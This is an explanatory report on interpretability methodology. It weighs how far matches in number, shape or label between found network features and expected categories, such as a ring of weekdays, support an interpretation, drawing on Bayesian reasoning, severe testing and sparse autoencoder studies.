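# How Much Weight Structural Coincidences Deserve as Evidence for an Interpretation of a Neural Network

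## What a structural match is and where such matches come from

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and how they compute their outputs. Researchers often support an interpretation of a network by pointing to a structural match, which is an agreement in number, shape or arrangement between what an analysis finds in the network and what a theory predicts. For example, an analyst might find seven directions, or recurring patterns of internal activity, in a language model, which is a network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Because a week has seven days, the analyst concludes that the network represents the days of the week.

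The conclusion may well be true, but the number seven could have a source other than the week, and "represents weekdays" can mean several things, some much harder to establish than others. The coincidence's strength as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio (the probability of the match if the interpretation is true, divided by its probability if the interpretation is false), and nobody can estimate that ratio without knowing how the analyst arrived at seven.

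### Activations, features and the tools that find them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 entries. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe how the layers of a transformer, the standard design for language models, add their outputs to a running total. The activation at a given layer is therefore the sum of the token's initial encoding and the outputs of all earlier layers, so it makes sense to ask what was added to produce it.

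Researchers first looked at single neurons, but many stopped after finding neurons that respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. They now mostly look for features. In this report, a feature is a direction or unit in the activations that researchers take to represent one property of the input. A direction is a fixed pattern across all 2,304 entries, and each activation contains more or less of it.

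Definitions of "feature" differ on whether a feature must have a causal effect. Barez and colleagues count a structure as a feature only if it both predicts a concept and causally influences the behaviour connected with that concept. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, call any subspace of the activations a feature and leave its meaning as an open empirical question. Under the stricter definition, an analyst who calls seven directions "weekday features" is claiming that they affect what the network does, and counting the directions does not show that they do.

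The most common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on a large store of activations. It rewrites each activation x as a sum:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

The d's are directions that the SAE learns once and uses for every input, and b is a learned constant. The z's are weights that change from input to input, and most of them are zero. The researcher fixes the dictionary size, m, before training. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the weights, so a larger λ leaves fewer directions active at a time. Some versions set the number of active directions directly. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a dictionary of 73,728 directions for Gemma-2-2B, 32 times the length of the activation, and tried between 80 and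 320 active directions per token.

This procedure doesn't determine how many of the 73,728 directions should represent weekdays, and a good reconstruction doesn't show that the network itself uses those directions. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), the SAE either recovers features that the network uses or imposes a new coordinate system in which the activations are merely easier to describe. If every activation were a sum of a few directions, and the combinations varied enough, a classical theorem would settle the question, because the data would determine the dictionary up to the order and scale of its entries. Network activations break these conditions because their features tend to occur together. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adds that researchers tend to enlarge the dictionary, or allow more active directions, without a clear justification.

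Principal component analysis (PCA), an older and simpler method, finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Plotting the points along two of these directions, called components, gives a flat picture of data with thousands of dimensions. PCA produces such a picture for any set of points, and the researcher chooses which two components to plot. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the days of the week arranged in a ring inside GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The ring is clearest in the second and third components, because the first tracks the overall strength of the activity.

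Clustering sorts points into groups. In k-means, the best-known method, the analyst picks a number k. The algorithm places k centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. It returns k groups even if the data contain none, and *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015) notes that many clustering algorithms do the same. *Drawing Lines in Psychological Space* (2026) gives an example using random data. A standard score of how well the clusters separate peaked at k = 10, though only by a very small margin, and the average profiles of the ten clusters looked different enough to be mistaken for real subgroups.

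With a probe, the researcher instead starts from a property and looks for it in the activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations whose labels the researcher already knows, such as activations on "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on. If it can then name the day correctly from new activations, those activations contain information about the day. The researcher can also build a shape into the probe's target. Engels and colleagues trained a "circular probe", which learns to map the seven days to seven evenly spaced points on a circle. A ring in that probe's output is weaker evidence than a ring in a plain PCA plot, because it comes partly from the target the researchers chose, while PCA isn't given the order of the days.

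### Matches in number, in shape and in label

The analyst with seven directions has a match in number. Such matches are easy to state, and they are easy to get because the count usually depends on a cut-off. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), for example, picks out units that stand for months by keeping those that are active on at least 20% of the occurrences of some month name in a large text collection and on fewer than 1% of background tokens. Thresholds of 30% and 2% would also be reasonable, and there is no reason to expect them to give the same number of units. Even in the standard example, the count does not match exactly. In the language model Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues found points for the seven days and an eighth for "weekend", between Saturday and Sunday, and they found points for the seasons among the months.

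A match in shape or arrangement is stricter, because the parts must stand in the right relation to each other. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) averaged the activations for each weekday in three open models and found that the shortest closed tour through the seven averages visited the days in calendar order. Seven points allow 360 different closed tours, ignoring starting point and direction, so a random arrangement would produce calendar order about once in 360 tries. This makes luck a poor explanation of the weekday ring but does not rule out other explanations.

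In a match in label, a feature's label is the name of one of the theory's categories. A person or a language model writes the label after looking at text on which the feature is active. The match therefore depends on the choice of words, which can fit the feature badly, as the title of *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) illustrates. Joshi and colleagues point to the older practice of topic modelling, where labels gave meaning to arbitrary clusters of words. Good automated interpretability scores, which measure how well a language model can predict from the label where a feature is active, don't remove this worry. Korznikov and colleagues built SAEs with the directions, or the patterns of activity, held at or near random starting values, and these scored 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

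The three kinds of match often occur together. An analyst may find seven clusters, see that they lie in a ring, and name them after the days of the week. If the analyst chose the number of clusters and wrote the labels with the week already in mind, only the ring is evidence independent of the theory.

### Where a match can come from instead

A rival explanation is anything other than the proposed interpretation that would also produce the match. Most are a form of chance or an effect of the method or the training text.

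Chance is the most familiar source of structural matches. An analyst who finds seven of anything can compare them with the weekdays, the colours of the rainbow or the notes of a major scale, and one of these will fit if the analyst judges the match a little leniently.

A match can come from the method rather than from chance. When Engels and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial points spread evenly around a circle, an SAE with two directions used both, and one with ten spaced them out around the circle. A circle has no natural number of parts, so an SAE with seven directions would presumably have spaced seven around it. An analyst who didn't know that the number had been set in advance might have linked them to the days of the week.

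The training text is a subtler rival explanation, because the structure it produces is real and stable and would appear again in another network. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show that how often two months occur near each other in text depends on the time between them. This regularity is enough to arrange the months in a circle even in simple word embeddings, which learn only from such counts. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the mathematics to other symmetries and derive, among other results, the circle of fifths from the statistics of musical chords. Repeating the analysis on a second model trained on similar text does much more to rule out chance than to rule out this explanation, since the second model inherits the same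 regularities.

### What the match is supposed to prove

Whether a rival does any damage depends on what the analyst wants to conclude. "The network represents weekdays" can stand for any of four claims:

1. The information is present: one can tell from the activations which day the text mentions.
2. The network organises it this way: the days lie in a ring, or in seven separate groups.
3. The network uses it this way: the ring plays the part in producing the output that the interpretation gives it.
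4. The network works as people do: it handles weekdays by the same steps, or with the same concepts, as a person.

By itself, a successful probe supports only the claim that information is present in the activations. Joshi and colleagues give the example of refusal, where a model declines a request. If activations at some layer predict refusal, then refusal is decodable there, but this doesn't show that the layer computes it. An earlier layer might encode something else that affects both the activations and the refusal. To test whether the activations influence refusal, a researcher has to change them and observe the output.

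Philosophical work on representation makes a similar distinction. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses three criteria that Harding proposed in 2023. A pattern of activations represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information in its task, and the pattern can misrepresent. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts all three and takes the last to mean that an intervention can make the representation wrong. For example, if researchers insert the pattern for Tuesday while the network processes a sentence about Monday, the network should continue as if it had read Tuesday. *Representation in large language models* drops this last criterion, on the ground that misrepresentation alone explains nothing. Both papers still require that the system use the information, so on either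 view a pattern that only carries information about a property does not represent it.

Claims about organisation need care because the same shape can have more than one interpretation. Seven points in a ring, one for each day of the week, may mark places on a continuous scale of time, or they may be separate states that happen to lie in a circle. A smooth curve drawn through them looks the same in both cases. Gupta and colleagues tested the space between the days and favoured the interpretation that they are separate states. A claim about organisation may also be incomplete. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction researchers have found, and can use to change behaviour, may be only one of several ways the network encodes the same concept.

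Arguments from shape most often go wrong when they move from how a network organises information to how it uses that information, as the weekday ring shows. Engels and colleagues asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. They then moved the activation on the named day to another day's place on the ring. In the early layers this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did, so the ring matters to the output. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that the closely related Llama-3.1-8B calculates such answers by ordinary addition rather than by moving round the ring. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and only afterwards converts 14 into February. The two results are compatible, because later layers get the day or month named in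 the question from the ring, while the addition happens elsewhere, in a different form. Anyone claiming that the network uses the ring therefore has to specify whether it does so to represent the day or month in the question or to calculate the answer.

Even a correct account of use does not establish the fourth claim. Turning August into 8, adding, and turning the sum back into a month resembles what a person might do on paper, but Feucht and colleagues traced the model's addition to 28 neurons in separate groups, and each group computes the sum as a position on a circle of a different size. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) explains why one circle is not enough. On a circle with five positions, 14 falls in the same place as 4, 9 and 19, and the model needs a circle with twenty positions to tell them apart. The model's procedure therefore resembles the one people learn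 at school only in outline. A match with human categories is coarser still, so it gives even less information about the steps in between.

The rival explanations affect these claims differently. If chance or the method produced the seven directions, the analyst loses the evidence for how the network organises weekdays, although a probe might still show that the information is present. If the training text produced the ring of months, the claims about presence and organisation both still hold, because the months do lie in a circle and one can read the month off it. But the circle would be there whether or not the network calculates with it, so it is no longer evidence that the network does.

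## How to weigh a match: compare its probability under each explanation

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows in numbers why a ring that would be there anyway is no evidence that the network calculates with it. For an interpretation I and a match M, the rule is:

P(I | M) / P(not-I | M) = [P(I) / P(not-I)] × [P(M | I) / P(M | not-I)]

The bar means "given". The left side is the posterior odds, the odds on the interpretation after the analyst has seen the match. The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, the odds before the match, and the second is the likelihood ratio. Odds of 4 to 1 correspond to a probability of 4/5, or 0.8.

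The match raises the odds of an interpretation only if the likelihood ratio is above 1, meaning that the match is more probable under that interpretation than under the alternative. If the match is certain under both, it does not support the interpretation.

The difficult term is usually P(M | not-I), because "the interpretation is false" covers every rival explanation at once. Its value is an average of the match's probability under each rival, weighted by how plausible that rival was beforehand:

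P(M | not-I) = w₁ P(M | R₁) + w₂ P(M | R₂) + …

The weights w add up to 1. A rival with a small weight can still contribute most of the sum if the match is likely under that rival and very unlikely under the others.

### A worked example: seven weekdays on a circle

Suppose an analyst averages a network's activations for each day of the week and finds that the seven averages lie on a circle in calendar order. The interpretation is that the network uses this circle to calculate with days, so that it computes "two days after Monday" by moving two steps around it.

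The 360 possible orders for the weekdays come from a general formula. There are n! ways to put n items in n places on a circle, but this counts each order 2n times, because the circle can be turned to n positions and read in either direction. That leaves n!/(2n) = (n−1)!/2 different orders, which is 3 for four seasons and 19,958,400 for twelve months. Finding the seasons in the right order is therefore weak evidence, since it would happen by chance one time in three.

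Suppose the analyst gives the interpretation a prior probability of 0.2 and thinks that, if it is true, the analysis will show the ring with probability 0.8. If chance is the only other explanation, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ (1/360) = 288. The prior odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so the posterior odds are 72 and the posterior probability is about 0.99.

Now suppose the analyst remembers that the statistics of the training text can arrange calendar words in a circle, and gives this explanation half of the total probability assigned to the rival explanations. If this explanation is right, the ring appears with probability 0.9, whatever the network does with it. Then P(M | not-I) = 0.5 × 1/360 + 0.5 × 0.9 ≈ 0.451. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.8 and the posterior probability to 0.31, although the data are the same.

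The rival doesn't need half the weight to do damage:

| Share of the rivals' probability given to the training text | Likelihood ratio | Posterior probability of the interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 288 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 68 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 8.6 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 0.31 |
| 100% | 0.9 | 0.18 |

In the last row, the ring lowers the probability of the interpretation from 0.2 to 0.18, because the training text makes the ring a little more likely than the interpretation does.

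A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the observed one. Here it is 1/360, or about 0.003, in every row of the table, so the analyst can't use it to decide which row applies. With twelve months instead of seven days, the p-value would be 55,440 times smaller, but the posterior probability would rise only from 0.307 to 0.308 if the other numbers stayed the same and the training text kept its half share. Almost all of P(M | not-I) comes from the training text, and that contribution doesn't depend on how likely chance is to produce the match.

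Finding the ring in a second network lowers the posterior slightly, from 0.31 to 0.28, if the same explanation holds for both networks and each explanation gives the second ring the same probability as the first. This is because the training-text explanation gives each ring a slightly higher probability.

The 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 are illustrative guesses, and null comparisons can replace some of them with measurements. Still, the low posterior is plausible, given that Feucht and colleagues found ordinary addition in Llama-3.1-8B.

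### Improbable events and coincidences

Improbability alone does not make a match impressive, as Griffiths (2004) argues with coin tosses in *Causes, Coincidences, and Theories*. Eight heads in a row have a probability of 1 in 256, but so does any other particular sequence of eight tosses, including ones that nobody would remark on. On 11 September 2002 a New York lottery drew the digits 9-1-1, and people looked for explanations, although 7-2-3 would have been just as improbable. Calendar order is likewise no less probable by chance than any of the other 359 orders of the weekdays, but it stands out because some explanation other than chance would make it likely.

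Griffiths traces the idea to the mathematician Laplace, who imagined finding letters on a table that spelled "Constantinople". Because the word is in use, we conclude that somebody arranged them. If no language contained the word, the same arrangement would not make us suspect any particular cause.

Griffiths compares a fair coin with a coin that someone is influencing to an unknown degree. If every degree of influence is equally likely, the second hypothesis gives each number of heads from 0 to 8 in eight flips the same probability, 1/9. Eight heads then have a likelihood ratio of (1/9) ÷ (1/256), or about 28, in favor of influence. A hypothesis that predicted eight heads with certainty would have a ratio of 256. Similarly, a match gives less support to an interpretation of a network if that interpretation would have fitted many shapes equally well.

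The conclusion to draw from a ratio of 28 depends on the prior. Griffiths gave students the same figures, described either as the results of people trying to influence coin tosses with their minds or as the numbers of male rats born after a drug treatment. The students found 63 males out of 100 about as convincing as 87 heads out of 100. The prior probabilities that best fitted their answers had a median of 0.23 for the drug and 0.0004 for psychic powers. With those priors, eight out of eight would give posteriors of about 0.89 for the drug and 0.01 for psychic powers.

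Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2007), in *From mere coincidences to meaningful discoveries*, use this difference to define a coincidence as an event that supports an alternative to the accepted theory, but not necessarily by enough to overcome the alternative's low prior probability. The definition explains how coincidences can lead both to discoveries and to superstition. In 1854 the London physician John Snow noticed that cholera cases clustered around a water pump, which supported his correct theory that infected water spreads the disease. In 1944 Londoners saw clusters in where German flying bombs fell. After the war R. D. Clarke divided part of south London into small squares and counted the bombs that had landed in each. The 537 bombs were distributed as one would expect if they had fallen at random.

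Griffiths and Tenenbaum conclude that people judge the strength of coincidences fairly well but overrate the plausibility of new causes. Few interpretations of a neural network are as implausible as psychic powers, so a low prior will seldom keep interpretability researchers from accepting a weak match. Avoiding that mistake depends more on whether they have considered rival explanations.

In 1989, the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller defined a coincidence as a surprising concurrence that seems meaningful but has no apparent causal connection. They attributed many coincidences to the number of opportunities for them to occur. Under their "law of truly large numbers", almost any outrageous event becomes likely in a large enough sample. For example, if each direction in an SAE with 73,728 directions had a 1 in 360 chance of showing some pattern, about 205 of them would show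 it.

### Near matches

The number of opportunities also grows when the analyst accepts near matches. Diaconis and Mosteller calculated that a group needs about 1.2 × √(365/(2k+1)) people for an even chance that two of them were born within k days of each other. For an exact match (k = 0), that is 23 people. If birthdays one day apart also count, 14 are enough (DasGupta 2005).

The same thing happens with the weekdays. Suppose the analyst would also have reported a success if two neighbouring days had changed places. There are seven such orders, so together with the correct one, 8 of the 360 orders now count as a match, and the probability under chance rises to 1 in 45. Even with chance as the only rival, the likelihood ratio drops from 288 to 36 and the posterior from 0.99 to 0.90. These lower values apply even if the days turn out to be in perfect order, unless the analyst reports that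 the order is perfect and would have treated a near miss as weaker evidence.

People's intuitions take account of how narrow a pattern is. Griffiths asked 93 students to imagine meeting groups of people and to rate how big a coincidence their birthdays were. Four people born on 3 August got a higher rating than four born on the 17th of different months, who got a higher rating than four born in January. A Bayesian model that gives more weight to narrower patterns ranked the groups much as the students did, with a rank correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.12 when that feature was removed.

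### Whether the theory has to come first

Many scientists would trust the ring of weekdays more if the analyst had predicted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) explains that the older philosophical literature called a consequence of a theory a prediction if nobody had yet verified it when the theory was constructed, and an accommodation if somebody had. For example, Edmond Halley noticed that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 had followed similar paths at intervals of about 76 years, and concluded that they were the same comet. His theory accommodated those three appearances and predicted a fourth for 1758. The comet returned in December of that year.

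Predictivists hold that evidence supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it. Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, lists Leibniz, Huygens, Peirce and Popper among them. John Maynard Keynes, however, thought it didn't matter whether a hypothesis was proposed before or after its instances were examined. Bayes' rule seems to support Keynes, since it has no term for when a theory was proposed.

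Yet scientists do care whether a prediction came before the data. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, discuss a scientist who already has the data and pretends to have predicted them. This looks like serious misconduct, and the natural explanation is that the scientist is claiming more support for the theory than it has. If accommodating known data always supported a theory as much as predicting new data, it would be hard to see what the scientist gained by lying.

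Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, take a middle position, suggesting that accommodation is a bad method only when nothing guards against overfitting. Overfitting means fitting a theory so closely to the data that it also fits chance patterns in them. For example, an analyst might search many pairs of PCA components and report the pair in which the weekdays form the best ring. That ring may be due partly to the particular sentences in the sample. If the analyst chooses the pair using half of the sentences and the same pair shows the ring in the other half, overfitting is a much weaker objection, even though the theory came after the data.

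On this view, a match is weaker evidence the more freedom the analyst had to make theory and data agree. Someone who finds seven clusters and then looks for a theory with seven categories has more freedom than someone who unexpectedly finds the weekdays in calendar order, because the order of the week was fixed before the network was trained. Bayes' rule can include this freedom through P(M | not-I), the probability of the match if the interpretation is false, which rises with the number of theories or plots the analyst could have chosen from.

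When a hypothesis is formed after seeing the data, the usual remedy is to test it on new data, but this doesn't rule out every rival explanation. Diaconis (1978) describes card-guessing experiments in which the psychic researcher S. G. Soal noticed that the guesses seemed to match the card two places further down in the deck, instead of the intended one. Soal reanalysed the old data with this hypothesis and collected new data, and the pattern held up. Diaconis reports that almost everyone found this procedure acceptable. The experiments remained in dispute because critics claimed that the records were unreliable, and unreliable records could have produced the pattern in both sets of data.

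### Severe tests

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo thinks that a theory needs to have passed a severe test, and that the debate about timing misses this point. In *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts* (2008), she writes that a hypothesis passes a severe test if the data fit it and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit if the hypothesis were false. When the probabilities can be calculated, the severity is 1 minus the probability of getting a fit at least this good if the hypothesis is false.

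This standard allows some theories constructed from the data. In an example Mayo takes from Hitchcock and Sober, Marsha measures her desk with a tape and concludes that it is 150 centimetres wide, give or take one. She uses the same data to form the hypothesis and to support it, and her procedure is certain to produce some width. But it would rarely produce a wrong one, so the conclusion is well tested.

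Mayo contrasts this with a study that compares breast-fed and bottle-fed children on 20 factors and reports only the one with the smallest p-value, about 0.05. If there are no real differences, the probability of finding at least one p-value that small is about 0.64. The severity is therefore about 0.36, instead of the 0.95 calculated from the reported p-value alone.

Hitchcock and Sober objected that Mayo's criterion can't separate Marsha's measurement from the study of the children. If one asks how likely the procedure was to find some hypothesis that fits, both fail. If one asks only about the particular hypothesis that came out, as though the researchers had fixed it in advance, both pass. Mayo replies that one should instead ask how often the whole procedure, including the way it selects a hypothesis, would lead to a false conclusion.

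The shortest-tour analysis by Gupta and colleagues resembles Marsha's measurement, because it would probably have shown a different order of the days if there had been one. The claim that the days are not arranged at random passes with a severity of 359/360, or about 0.997. But the claim that the network calculates by moving round the ring has a severity of at most 0.1, because in the worked example the training text alone would have produced the ring with probability 0.9. Mayo lists mistaking chance for a real effect and inferring the wrong cause for an effect as separate typical errors.

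### Where the two approaches disagree

The severity of 0.1 doesn't depend on how plausible anyone finds the explanation from the training text, but the Bayesian posterior depends heavily on it. An analyst who gives that explanation only 1% of the rivals' probability gets a posterior of 0.94 for an interpretation that, by Mayo's standard, the ring has hardly tested. Mayo (2019) argues in *Severe Testing* that being well tested and being probable are different goals, and that this is why experts so often disagree about statistical reform.

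Mayo's standard can seem too strict. General relativity predicts nearly the same planetary motions as Newton's theory of gravity, so most of the observations that fitted Newton's theory would have fitted about as well if it were false. One answer is to judge a test's severity only for the part of a hypothesis it examines. The observations may have severely tested what Newton's theory implies about the force between the sun and the planets at ordinary speeds, without testing the whole theory. Similarly, a researcher studying a network could claim only that the days lie in a ring and leave claims about the calculation for another test.

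There is also a dispute about whether results that an analysis could have produced but didn't should count. Mayo (2025) traces it to the likelihood principle, which says that once the data are in, only their probability under each hypothesis matters. A researcher who keeps collecting data until a standard 95% interval excludes zero is certain to succeed eventually, even if the true value is zero. Mayo regards this as a reason to discount the result. Supporters of the principle think the same data mean the same thing regardless of when the researcher planned to stop.

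Researchers also disagree about the value of preregistration, which means recording a hypothesis and planned analysis before seeing the data. The psychologist Daniël Lakens defends it because it lets others judge how severe a test was, in Mayo's sense. Rubin (2025) describes two cases in which it doesn't make that judgement any easier.

For structural matches, the approaches differ less than they seem to. Hardly anyone calculates how probable each hypothesis makes the raw activations, which have thousands of numbers per token. Researchers instead report a summary, such as "the weekdays form a ring in calendar order", and the probability of having such a summary to report depends on how they searched. If an analyst would have reported the ring from any of 20 independent plots, the probability of finding it by chance is about 1 in 18 instead of 1 in 360. The posterior in the worked example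 then falls from 0.99 to 0.79, even if chance is the only rival and the 0.8 is unchanged. A Bayesian who wants to use the match as evidence therefore needs to know about the other 19 plots as much as Mayo does.

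## When the number of features or clusters equals the number of expected categories

An analyst who reports a matching number could usually have reported a different one by changing a setting. Someone who finds seven weekday features in an SAE has chosen how many directions the SAE could learn, how many could be active at once, how reliably a direction must respond to weekdays to count, and when two similar directions count as one. Someone who finds seven clusters may have set k-means to produce seven. If other reasonable settings would have given five or twelve, the match with the seven days of the week is weak evidence, because the analyst's choices helped produce it.

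### Dictionary size and feature splitting

Zhang and Wang (2026) explain in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that an SAE's dictionary can be too small or too large. If it has fewer directions than the layer has concepts, the SAE either misses some concepts or makes one direction stand for several. If it has more, some directions are never active or several stand for the same concept. Nobody knows the right number of directions for a real language model, and there may not be one.

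Features often split when the dictionary grows. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites a direction that was active on base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger SAE, three directions replaced it: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII characters. An analyst whose theory had either one or three categories for such text could have found a match.

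To see what a larger SAE adds, Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 directions. They inserted directions from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some directions improved the reconstruction, which meant the smaller SAE had been missing something. For example, the SAE with 1,536 directions had one for the phrase "make sure", which had no counterpart in the SAE with 768. Others made the reconstruction worse, because the smaller SAE already represented the information and now represented it twice.

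The directions in a larger SAE sometimes combine those in a smaller one instead of splitting them into finer parts. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six directions, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. An SAE with room for nine can learn one for every combination and use only one per input. Training rewards SAEs for using few directions at a time, so it favours the nine combinations. An analyst who expects either six or nine categories can therefore find a dictionary size that produces that number.

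Something similar seems to happen in GPT-2. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of an existing one, and it rewrote the direction for Einstein as a combination that included scientists, famous people and Germany. Such combinations explained only about 55% of the variance in the directions, so the original SAE may also have learned things that the combinations don't capture. The researchers conclude that there is probably no size at which an SAE gives a unique and complete list of indivisible features. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing one that suits the task. This is sensible if the goal is a useful tool, but it means that an SAE's size can't support a theory about how many categories the network has.

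### Cut-offs and merging rules

After training, the analyst still has to decide which directions to count, as with the cut-offs in the study of month features. A cut-off can also determine how many directions belong to one category. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for directions in SAEs for Gemma-2-2B that mark the first letter of a word. One SAE had two for L, one active on the capital and the other on the lower-case letter. They counted an additional direction if it raised a classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, by more than 0.03. In cases like this one the gain was between 0.05 and 0.1, so with a cut-off of 0.15, L would have had only one feature.

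Analysts also need a rule for merging near-duplicates. They usually set a minimum cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 for two directions that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Leask and colleagues used a threshold of 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma 2 when matching directions between SAEs of different sizes.

The coloured shapes show how much this choice can matter. If the six underlying directions are at right angles and equally strong, two combinations that share a colour or a shape, such as "blue square" and "blue circle", have a cosine similarity of 0.5. An analyst who merges directions only above 0.7 will count nine features. With a threshold of 0.4, the analyst will count one, because each combination merges with those that share its colour or shape, and these links connect all nine.

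### Sparsity and feature absorption

The limit on how many directions are active at once also affects what the features stand for. Chanin and colleagues found a direction that seemed to mark words starting with S, but it was not active on the word "short". A more specific direction for "short", which contained a "starts with S" component, was active instead. Switching off this specific direction made the model much less likely to name the right first letter, but the effect was no longer significant when they first removed the "starts with S" component from it.

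Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. Since "short" always starts with S, the SAE can represent both facts with one active direction instead of two, and the reconstruction is just as good. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and it was more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries or fewer active directions.

Absorption can occur even when an SAE has exactly as many directions as there are features. Chanin and colleagues generated artificial data from four features and trained an SAE with four directions. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When the second feature occurred only together with the first, one direction stood for the first feature but was inactive whenever the second was present, and another stood for a mixture of the two.

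For each of the 26 letters, the researchers in the same study trained a probe and picked the SAE direction most similar to it. This procedure would have produced 26 "first-letter" directions whatever the SAE had learned. The researchers didn't present the number as a finding, but a reader told only that the SAE had 26 first-letter features could easily mistake it for one.

The sparsity setting can cause errors without any such hierarchy. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied L0, the average number of active directions per input. They began with five artificial features, with an average of two present per input, and made the first feature tend to occur with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. With an L0 of 1.8, the SAE mixed some of the first feature into its directions for each of the other four, even though training started from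 the correct solution.

An SAE with this problem can still reconstruct its inputs well. In a larger simulation, with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE with an L0 of 5, and its mean squared error was 2.73. An SAE they built from the true features, also with an L0 of 5, had an error of 4.88. A researcher choosing between them by reconstruction error would therefore pick the trained SAE over the one with the true features.

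Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a different way to choose L0, which is to minimize the overlap between the SAE's directions and the activations. If each direction stands for a single feature, most directions should overlap little with any given activation, because most features are absent from it. In the simulation, the overlap was smallest at the true L0 of 11. They also apply the idea to real language models and conclude that most SAEs in use have too low an L0. If they are right, many published feature counts come from dictionaries whose entries each mix several features.

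### A matching count with almost no correct features

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs whose dictionary size and L0 both matched the data. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and treated these as the true features. Each feature was present with probability 0.00625, so an average of 20 were present at a time, and each artificial activation was the sum of the features present, with varying strengths. They then trained four kinds of SAE with a dictionary size of 3,200 and an L0 of 20.

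They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average. They measured recovery by comparing each true feature with the most similar direction in the SAE. Three of the four kinds of SAE reached an explained variance of about 0.67, which many researchers would consider reasonably good. But all three recovered almost none of the 3,200 true features. BatchTopK, for example, recovered only 3 with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

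The researchers set the number of directions equal to the number of true features, 3,200. The two numbers would have matched whether the SAE recovered every feature or none, so the match had a probability of 1 in both cases and a likelihood ratio of 1.

The fourth kind, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. It allows exactly 20 active directions for every activation, while BatchTopK only enforces that number as an average over a batch. Korznikov and colleagues think the stricter limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. TopK's success also shows that the data contained enough information to find the features, so a lack of information doesn't explain why the other three failed.

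In real networks some features are far more common than others, so the researchers ran a second version in which the rarest features appeared in about one in 300,000 activations and the most common in about one in 16. Each activation still contained 20 features on average. All four kinds of SAE now had an explained variance of about 0.71, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

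The simulation may be harsher than reality in one respect, because it has 20 features present in 100 dimensions, or one for every five. The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B had one active direction for every 7 to 29 dimensions. If the true features are similarly sparse, they may be easier to separate. But in a real network nobody can check the directions against the true features, and the dictionary size doesn't show whether they match.

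### Different random seeds

Training an SAE starts from random numbers determined by a value called the seed. If the features belonged to the network rather than to the training run, changing the seed should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their seeds. They paired each direction in one SAE with a direction in the other to maximize the average similarity. An SAE uses one set of weights to detect a feature and another to add it to the reconstruction. They counted a feature as shared only if both sets led to the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

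By this standard, two SAEs with about 32,000 directions each for the small model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 directions for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these had convincing labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest partner in another SAE responded to something quite different.

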